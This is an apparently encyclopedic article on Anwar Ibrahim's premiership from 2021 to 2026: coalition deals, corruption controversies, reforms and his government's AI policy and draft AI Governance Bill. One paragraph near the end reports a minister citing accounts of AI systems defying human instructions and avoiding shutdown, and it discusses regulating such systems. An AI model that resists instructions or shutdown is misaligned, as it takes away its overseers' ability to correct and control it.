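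Muhyiddin declared a state of emergency in January 2021, which suspended parliament for months. He resigned on 16 August after part of UMNO withdrew its support. Anwar again sought the premiership but had only 105 supporters to 114 for UMNO's Ismail Sabri Yaakob. This time he made a deal in which PH agreed to leave Ismail Sabri in office in return for reforms, including a constitutional amendment against party-hopping, which took effect in October 2022. Members who leave their party now lose their seats, but those whose party expels them keep theirs, and a whole party can still change sides. A prime minister therefore had to win over party leaders rather than individual members.

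### 19 to 25 November 2022

Ismail Sabri called an early election for 19 November. Anwar moved to Tambun, a seat in Perak, and won it. PH came first with 82 seats on 38.0% of the vote. PN, which UMNO had since left, won 73 seats and gained one more in a delayed contest in December. BN won 30, its worst result ever. For the first time in a federal election, no coalition won a majority.

By Sunday both Anwar and Muhyiddin were claiming a majority. Muhyiddin was ahead at first, with about 102 seats, because the ruling coalitions of Sarawak (GPS) and Sabah (GRS) said they would work with him. Anwar had 82 seats, and BN's 30 would give him exactly the 112 needed for a majority. Neither man could govern without BN's help. The palace asked the party leaders to name their choice by Monday afternoon.

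On Monday the leaders of BN and Anwar's coalition, PH, met at a Kuala Lumpur hotel but reached no decision. The palace extended the deadline by a day. On Tuesday BN announced that it would support neither side. The king found that nobody had a majority, called in both candidates and proposed that PH and PN govern together. Muhyiddin refused, saying that his coalition had already decided not to work with PH.

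The king met leaders of BN and GPS on Wednesday and summoned Malaysia's other hereditary rulers to a special meeting. By Thursday morning, 24 November, UMNO's supreme council had agreed to join a unity government, provided that PN did not lead it. The rulers met, the palace announced Anwar's appointment, and he took the oath that afternoon. Muhyiddin said he had signed declarations from 115 MPs and challenged Anwar to prove his majority. On Friday PN turned down an invitation to join the government and went into opposition, while GRS switched its support to Anwar.

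| Supporters of Anwar | Seats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| PH, with two small allied parties | 82 | 82 |
| BN | 30 | 112 |
| GPS (Sarawak) | 23 | 135 |
| GRS (Sabah) | 6 | 141 |
| Warisan (Sabah) | 3 | 144 |
| Two one-seat parties and two independents | 4 | 148 |

Amending the constitution requires a two-thirds majority, or 148 of the 222 seats. The last 36 seats came easily, because parties from Sabah and Sarawak usually prefer to be in the federal government, whoever leads it. BN's 30 were harder to secure. In 2021 Zahid had ruled out working with Anwar, but he had also ruled out Bersatu, which had taken members from UMNO and was now taking its voters. The king's role is easy to exaggerate, since his own proposal failed, but by asking for a unity government he gave UMNO a respectable reason to break its word.

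Parliament met on 19 December and passed a motion of confidence in Anwar by voice vote, so there is no count of how members voted. Earlier that day his candidate for speaker had won by 147 votes to 74, which settled Muhyiddin's claim to a majority.

### The terms of the unity government

Three days before the confidence vote, the main partners had signed an agreement requiring their members to support Anwar on confidence motions and budgets. Members who did not would be treated as having resigned from their party, and would lose their seats under the new law. Anwar had already lost one government to defectors and plainly wanted to prevent that from happening again. PN called the agreement undemocratic, and it does put heavy pressure on members.

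Zahid became deputy prime minister and minister for rural development, and Fadillah Yusof of GPS became the second deputy. Zahid was then on trial on 47 charges of corruption, breach of trust and money laundering involving a charity he had founded. He denied the charges, but the judge had ruled in January 2022 that the prosecution's case was strong enough to require a defence. Anwar, who had campaigned against corruption for 24 years, now depended on the party Zahid led for his majority.

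He also made himself finance minister. PH had promised in 2018 that the prime minister would not hold that post, because Najib had held both jobs during the 1MDB affair. Anwar declined a salary as prime minister, and in December 2023 he brought in Amir Hamzah Azizan, who had run the state pension fund, as second finance minister, but he remained finance minister himself.

### Zahid's discharge

On 4 September 2023 prosecutors asked the High Court to halt Zahid's trial so that they could investigate further. The judge granted a "discharge not amounting to an acquittal", which ends a trial but allows prosecutors to bring the charges again. Opposition parties and anti-corruption groups saw the discharge as Zahid's reward for keeping Anwar in power. MUDA, a one-seat party led by Syed Saddiq, left the government in protest, reducing the government's support to 147 MPs.

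Anwar replied that the attorney-general had made the decision and that he himself had not interfered. The constitution does let the attorney-general start or stop prosecutions, but the attorney-general is also the government's legal adviser, and the king appoints him on the prime minister's advice. No evidence has emerged that Anwar gave an order, but outsiders have no good way to tell under this system. Anwar's supporters had made much the same complaint about his own prosecutions. Reformers want to give the power over prosecutions to an independent public prosecutor.

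The government soon recovered its two-thirds majority. Between late 2023 and early 2024, six Bersatu members declared support for Anwar without leaving their party, a shift in allegiance much like those that had brought down PH in 2020. Bersatu tried to have their seats declared vacant, but the speaker refused.

### The record to December 2026

Parliament has passed several reforms under Anwar. In 2023 it abolished the mandatory death penalty and set legal limits on public borrowing. In 2024 it amended the constitution so that Malaysian mothers could pass on citizenship to children born abroad. The government also ended the blanket diesel subsidy in peninsular Malaysia, a costly policy that earlier governments had been afraid to cut. The later Parliamentary Services Act reduced the executive's control over how parliament is run. Anwar says earlier prime ministers held on to such powers for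 decades, according to The Star's *Parliamentary reforms restore House autonomy, says Anwar* (2026).

His record is weaker on laws that governments use against their critics. By the end of 2025 his government had not repealed the Sedition Act or the security law that replaced the ISA, under which he was twice detained. The newer security law lets police hold suspects for up to 28 days without charge.

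The government's most visible defeat came on 2 March 2026, over an amendment limiting any prime minister to ten years in office. Past service would have counted, which would have barred Mahathir for good and left Najib about one more year. Anwar said the limit "starts with me". The bill got 146 votes, two short of the 148 needed. Nobody voted against it, but 44 members abstained and 32 were absent. The government had enough supporters on paper to pass the bill, so it bears some of the blame for not getting them into the chamber. In September the law minister said a bill was ready for another attempt (The Star's *Bill to limit PM's tenure ready for second reading, says Azalina* (2026)). In October the government presented both the term limit and the plan for a separate public prosecutor to the hereditary rulers (The Star's *Proposed PM term limit, AG-PP split presented to Conference of Rulers*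 (2026)).

PH has done badly in recent state elections. In August 2023 six states voted, and each side kept the three it already held. In Sabah in November 2025, PH won one of 73 seats, and the DAP lost all eight it contested. More defeats followed in other states in 2026. PKR has also had internal troubles. Rafizi Ramli, who devised the Kajang plan, resigned as economy minister in June 2025 after losing the party's deputy presidency to Anwar's daughter, Nurul Izzah. Her win revived accusations of nepotism.

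The most serious strain on the coalition in late 2026 concerned Najib, who had been in prison since August 2022 for abuse of power in a case linked to 1MDB. On 18 September he received a conditional pardon that let him serve the rest of his sentence under house arrest. The next day Anthony Loke, the transport minister and secretary-general of the DAP, announced his resignation in protest, though the party's other ministers stayed, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia's transport minister resigns in protest against house arrest* (2026). Loke said he would leave only when Najib's house arrest began. Anwar urged him to stay, arguing that corruption, not service, was a reason to resign, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia PM Anwar urges Transport Minister Anthony Loke to stay on* (2026).

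A court cleared the way for Najib's house arrest on 10 November and Loke resigned that day, as Mustafa and Lok reported in *Malaysian minister Loke resigns, as ex-PM Najib is set for homecoming* (2026). Anwar refused to accept the resignation. Analysts quoted in CNA's *What lies behind Malaysian PM Anwar’s refusal to accept veteran minister’s resignation* (2026) thought keeping Loke would spare Anwar a reshuffle and the risk of the coalition collapsing. Anwar cannot easily do without the DAP, which won 40 seats in 2022, or UMNO, which won 26. Many DAP voters regard Najib as the reason they voted out BN in 2018, while much of UMNO wants him home. Anwar is also badly placed to object to a pardon for Najib, because he returned to politics through one himself.

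PH was down to 75 seats by late 2026, but its opponents had split too. Muhyiddin now leads a separate alliance with 19 seats, which leaves PN with 49. Zahid has said he would rather dissolve parliament than see a reshuffle. Anwar showed no interest in an early election when reporters asked him on 25 November, saying his government had "more than a year left" (Busst, 2026, *Anwar again signals no early polls*). Parliament's five-year term ends in December 2027, and the election must follow within 60 days, by February 2028.

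## How AI and digital policy came onto his government's agenda (2022–2026)

Malaysia had been trying to build a high-technology economy for a quarter of a century before Anwar became prime minister. In 1996 Mahathir launched the Multimedia Super Corridor, a strip of land running about 50 kilometres south from central Kuala Lumpur to the new international airport. Technology companies that moved there could be exempt from income tax for up to ten years and hire as many foreign specialists as they liked, and the government promised not to censor the internet. Anwar was finance minister then, but the corridor was Mahathir's project.

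Anwar also inherited two newer plans. In February 2021 Muhyiddin's government published a digital economy blueprint called MyDIGITAL and set up a public company, MyDIGITAL Corporation, to oversee it. The government also gave conditional approval for Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Telekom Malaysia to build large data centres. The science ministry wrote a separate AI roadmap for 2021 to 2025.

### The Digital Ministry and the National AI Office

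Anwar's first cabinet had a single ministry for communications and digital affairs, under Fahmi Fadzil of PKR. In a reshuffle on 12 December 2023, he split it in two. Fahmi kept communications, including the regulator that licenses telecoms companies and polices online content. The new Digital Ministry went to Gobind Singh Deo of the DAP, who had been communications minister from 2018 to 2020. The ministry took over the agencies for digital business, cybersecurity and the protection of personal data. The reshuffle also raised the DAP's share of the cabinet from four ministers to five, so it is hard to tell how much Anwar was motivated by digital policy and how much by sharing out posts.

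A month later, on 16 January 2024, he launched AI untuk Rakyat ("AI for the People"), a free online course in the basics of AI. Rafizi Ramli's economy ministry and MyDIGITAL Corporation offered it in partnership with the American chipmaker Intel. Rafizi linked it to his plan to make Malaysia one of the world's top 20 centres for start-ups by 2030, which he called "very ambitious but not impossible to achieve", according to MyDIGITAL's *Official launch of AI Malaysia* (2026). The course was meant to interest students in AI careers and give everyone else a general understanding of AI, but it could not by itself supply the engineers that Rafizi's plan needed.

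The National AI Office (NAIO) was a more lasting step. The cabinet approved it on 28 August 2024 and Anwar opened it on 12 December, according to a National AI Office press release (2024). It was part of Gobind's ministry, and MyDIGITAL Corporation guided it for the first year. Its tasks for that year included a five-year action plan, a code of ethics and a framework for regulation. Anwar's budget for 2025 gave it RM10 million. The cabinet created the office without a new law, so NAIO could coordinate and advise but had no legal power over companies.

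The NAIO had existing work to coordinate, including the voluntary guidelines on AI ethics that the science ministry had published in September 2024, three months before the office opened. The NAIO began public consultation on the action plan only in July 2025, as an "initial step", according to the National AI Office's *NAIO Invites Public Input For National AI Action Plan* (2025).

As finance minister, Anwar provided RM20 million for the country's first AI faculty, at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia, and then RM50 million in the 2025 budget to extend AI teaching to other research universities. The 2026 budget included RM2 billion for a "sovereign AI cloud", intended to keep sensitive data on computers under Malaysian control. In October 2026, Gobind still described the cloud as a plan, by then under the 2027 budget, according to Astro Awani's *RUU Tadbir Urus AI tangani risiko autonomi, penyalahgunaan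 identiti*.

### Data centres, chips and ASEAN

Foreign companies were spending far more than the government. In March 2023 Amazon announced that it would invest about US$6 billion in Malaysian cloud services. In 2024 Microsoft followed with US$2.2 billion, Google with US$2 billion and Oracle with US$6.5 billion. Microsoft's commitment was roughly a thousand times the NAIO's first budget.

Many other data centres went to Johor, which had cheaper land and power than neighbouring Singapore. Singapore had also stopped approving new data centres between 2019 and 2022. The companies would probably have come without a Digital Ministry or an AI office, but their arrival gave the government a reason to have both. Ministers now had to decide what Malaysia should gain from the boom besides rent and electricity sales.

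Electricity is one of AI's main costs. In June 2026 Anwar told an energy conference that AI could make the power grid more efficient, but that its growth must not "outpace the sustainability ambitions it is also expected to support" (Xinhua's *Energy transition can be accelerated through AI* (2026)). At the same event, the chairman of the national power company, Tenaga Nasional, described how the company was expanding the grid to connect more data centres.

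The data centres also drew Malaysia into the rivalry between the United States and China over advanced chips. Malaysia's "sovereign" AI still depends on hardware whose supply other governments can restrict. In May 2025, Deputy Communications Minister Teo Nie Ching announced a national AI system running on chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Her office withdrew the remarks a day later, and the trade ministry said it was not a government project. In July the trade ministry began requiring permits to export American AI chips, which the US government feared were reaching China through countries such as Malaysia.

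Malaysia chaired the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025, which gave the government a year to seek regional support for its AI proposals. It proposed an ASEAN AI Safety Network through which member countries could share research on AI risks and develop common standards. Gobind's ministry led the work, and the region's leaders endorsed the network that October at their Kuala Lumpur summit, which Anwar chaired. ASEAN works by consensus and rarely binds its members, so the network can help governments that want to regulate AI but can't force others to.

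By then the government had also set a goal of making Malaysia an "AI Nation" by 2030. Gobind had used the phrase at the NAIO's launch, and Anwar put the goal into the five-year development plan he presented to parliament in July 2025. The phrase leaves unclear what would count as success.

### AI Malaysia

On 28 July 2026 Anwar launched AI Malaysia, the NAIO's successor, in Cyberjaya, the town built for Mahathir's corridor. AI Malaysia remains under the Digital Ministry, and its job is to speed up the use of AI in government, business and society. Xinhua's *Technology, AI advances must be balanced with human values, national identity* (2026) describes it as the "formal institutionalization" of the NAIO, and MyDIGITAL calls it the "core execution entity" for the 2026–2030 action plan. Gobind said the 2030 goal required industry, universities and the public to take part along with the government.

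AI Malaysia also houses the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, which is meant to test AI systems, assess their risks and develop safety standards. Almost four months after the launch, Gobind told parliament that the government was still developing the institute (Xinhua's *Malaysia considering measures, response mechanism for high-risk AI, says official* (2026)).

At the launch Anwar promoted an offer of free AI subscriptions for 100,000 people aged 18 to 30, and urged Malaysians not to lose out by resisting the technology (The Star's *Govt to offer free AI subscriptions for 100,000 youths, says PM* (2026)). The offer covers only a small part of an age group of several million. It also fits poorly with his statement to parliament in February that Malaysia "cannot merely be a market for AI consumption" (The Sun Daily's *AI Governance Bill to prioritise ethics, accountability* (2026)). Unless the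 software is Malaysian, free subscriptions mainly create more customers for foreign companies.

### Master it, but keep your values

Anwar's basic argument is that Malaysia should master AI fully and not reject it merely because of its risks, according to a report from the launch, *Malaysia perlu kuasai AI, bukan takutkan risikonya* (Mohd. Husni Mohd. Noor, 2026). He wants this to start in schools, with better science and technical education, teacher training and equipment. Otherwise, he argues, the country will not stay competitive.

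He nearly always adds a warning about values. At the NAIO's launch, he said he wanted Malaysians to write software so that the data AI generates would be "shaped by us, not solely influenced by Western, Eastern, or other systems' perspectives". In September 2026, he warned that AI would become dangerous if people used it irresponsibly, according to the Singapore newspaper Tamil Murasu (2026). A month later, he called for Malaysia to master AI and quantum computing while preserving its religious and cultural identity (The Star, *Tech advancement must not sideline faith, morals and culture, says PM*, 2026). This is close to ABIM's old argument that Islam should guide all of life.

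Anwar has also claimed that Western practice concentrates on technical and legal questions and gives less weight to moral ones. This is not very convincing, because the European Union's AI Act is largely about protecting fundamental rights, and the principles his own government has proposed, such as transparency and accountability, are common in Western guidelines too. His argument about who controls the technology is stronger. In Manila in November 2026, he argued that ASEAN must not let the commercial interests of a few global technology companies shape AI's future (The Star's *Anwar warns against tech giants dominating AI development, governance* (2026)). But his government has worked hard to attract some of those companies, and the more it relies on their investment, the harder it will be to impose conditions on them.

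### How much of this was Anwar's doing?

Anwar launched the literacy course, the NAIO and AI Malaysia in person, but the course came from Rafizi's ministry, and Gobind's ministry was responsible for the other two and the planned AI law. The science ministry wrote the 2024 guidelines.

Creating the Digital Ministry was Anwar's decision, since a prime minister chooses how to divide the cabinet's work. He was also responsible for the budgets, although ministries propose much of their contents. He put AI into the national development plan and was chair when ASEAN's leaders took up the safety network. His most personal contribution is probably his repeated argument about faith and national identity, but its effect on policy is harder to see. Gobind has done most of the detailed work since December 2023, and Rafizi left the government in June 2025.

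### The AI Governance Bill

Malaysia has no general law on AI. The government has been preparing an AI Governance Bill but has repeatedly missed its own target dates. In November 2025 Gobind said drafting was in its final phase (The Star's *AI Governance Bill imminent* (2025)). Three months later Anwar told parliament that the bill was at an early drafting stage and that a select committee would examine it, according to Malay Mail (2026). The government then planned to bring the bill to the cabinet in June, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-up* (2026). Instead, the NAIO published a consultation paper on 10 July and gave the public three weeks to reply.

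In September Gobind said he would table the bill by the first quarter of 2027 (The Star's *AI Governance Bill expected by early 2027, says Gobind* (2026)). On 24 November he was still telling parliament what the bill "would" do, and it did not appear to have been tabled by early December. If he keeps to the new date, parliament will have less than a year of its term left to pass the bill, and an early election would leave the next government to decide whether to continue with it.

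The bill outlined in the July paper would create a Central AI Authority to set safety rules, investigate incidents and help organisations adopt AI. It would cover developers, who build or modify an AI system, and deployers, who put it to use. It would apply to systems designed, sold or used in Malaysia, and to systems hosted abroad if a deployer based in Malaysia uses them. Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia public consultation on the AI Governance Bill* (2026) describes three levels of risk.

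| Level | Which systems | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Those developed or deployed with intent to cause harm | Prohibited |
| High | Those with no harmful intent behind them that still create a risk of harm | Risk assessment, documentation, human oversight, monitoring and measures to reduce the risk |
| Low | Those with no foreseeable material harm | General principles and lighter requirements |

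"Harm" here means death, bodily injury, unlawful loss of a fundamental liberty or a breach of any written law. Rahmat Lim & Partners (2026), another law firm, notes that this list is a baseline, so the government could add to it.

The ban depends on intent, which is unusual. The European Union bans certain uses of AI, such as some kinds of social scoring, even if the operator means well. Under the Malaysian proposal, a well-meant but dangerous system would be classed as high risk, and its owner could keep using it after taking precautions. The high-risk category could also become very large, because almost any widely used system creates some risk of breaking some law. Much will depend on how the authority weighs the likelihood, scale and reversibility of the harm.

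Developers and deployers would have to report AI incidents, including near misses, and members of the public could complain. A report would cover what happened, what harm might follow and what the organisation had done about it. The authority would use the reports to find patterns and tighten safeguards. Companies could also test new systems in a supervised "sandbox" without meeting every requirement at once.

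Khoo Poay Tiong, an MP from Anwar's coalition, asked in January and June how the law would hold anyone responsible for what an AI system does. Gobind answered in June that AI has no legal personality, so responsibility must fall on the people and organisations that develop, supply, operate or use it (Astro Awani's *Manusia, organisasi bertanggungjawab urus risiko sistem AI* (2026)). He wants the law to cover a system's whole life because a safe system can become risky when someone modifies it, connects it to other systems or uses it on a different group of people.

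In October Gobind told parliament that the government was aware of AI systems acting against human instructions and avoiding being switched off, citing reports by the American AI company Anthropic. The July proposal seems to have no separate category for this. A system that resists its operators, even though no one intended harm, would presumably count as high risk. The authority would then need people able to test for such behaviour, which makes the slow start of the Safety Institute more serious.

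The ministry also plans to require developers of chatbots aimed at children to build in content filters and carry out regular risk assessments (The Star, *Children's AI chatbots must be safe by design, says ministry*, 2026). In November Gobind said the government was working on crisis protocols for high-risk uses, and mentioned AI companions that children might become emotionally dependent on.

### Objections and the government's answers

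Some critics say the bill would cover too much. *Malaysia's proposed AI Governance Bill*, by Access Partnership, a consultancy that advises technology companies, warned that the bill could reach foreign cloud services, chipmakers and data centres and bring potentially onerous compliance requirements. Rodziah Ismail, a government MP, asked Anwar in February how he would avoid overburdening small businesses. He replied that the rules would depend on the level of risk. Gobind has said that the bill will complement existing laws and that the government does not plan to regulate AI output directly. Those assurances are reasonable, but they will mean little to a small company until it knows which systems count as high risk.

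Others worry that the bill would cover too little. An academic quoted by CSNET (2026), a cybersecurity research group at the University of Malaya, pointed out that data protection law does not clearly deal with an AI system that unfairly refuses someone a loan because of biased data. The bill might not either, because an unfair refusal causes no injury or loss of liberty. It would count as harm only if it broke another law or the government extended the bill's list of harms.

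The exemption for systems used solely for national defence or security is another weakness. Such exemptions are common, but Malaysian governments have long used security powers against critics, including Anwar. If the police used AI to watch political opponents and called it a security matter, the new authority might be unable to intervene.

The most recent dispute is about where Malaysians' data goes. On 2 December 2026, *Ahli Parlimen gesa kukuh kedaulatan data susulan risiko keselamatan* (Chung, 2026) reported that MPs from both sides wanted stronger legal protection. Wan Ahmad Fayhsal, from the opposition, proposed a separate Data Sovereignty Act and compared data to energy, water and food. Syahredzan Johan of the DAP said the government could draft either a separate bill or a broader one. Gobind had given the government's position in October, saying that controls on data should be proportionate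 to the risk and that Malaysia must stay open to trade and cross-border cooperation. He has a practical reason for caution, since strict rules on keeping data in the country could discourage some of the foreign companies whose investment the government wants. But his position does not specify which data companies would have to keep in Malaysia.
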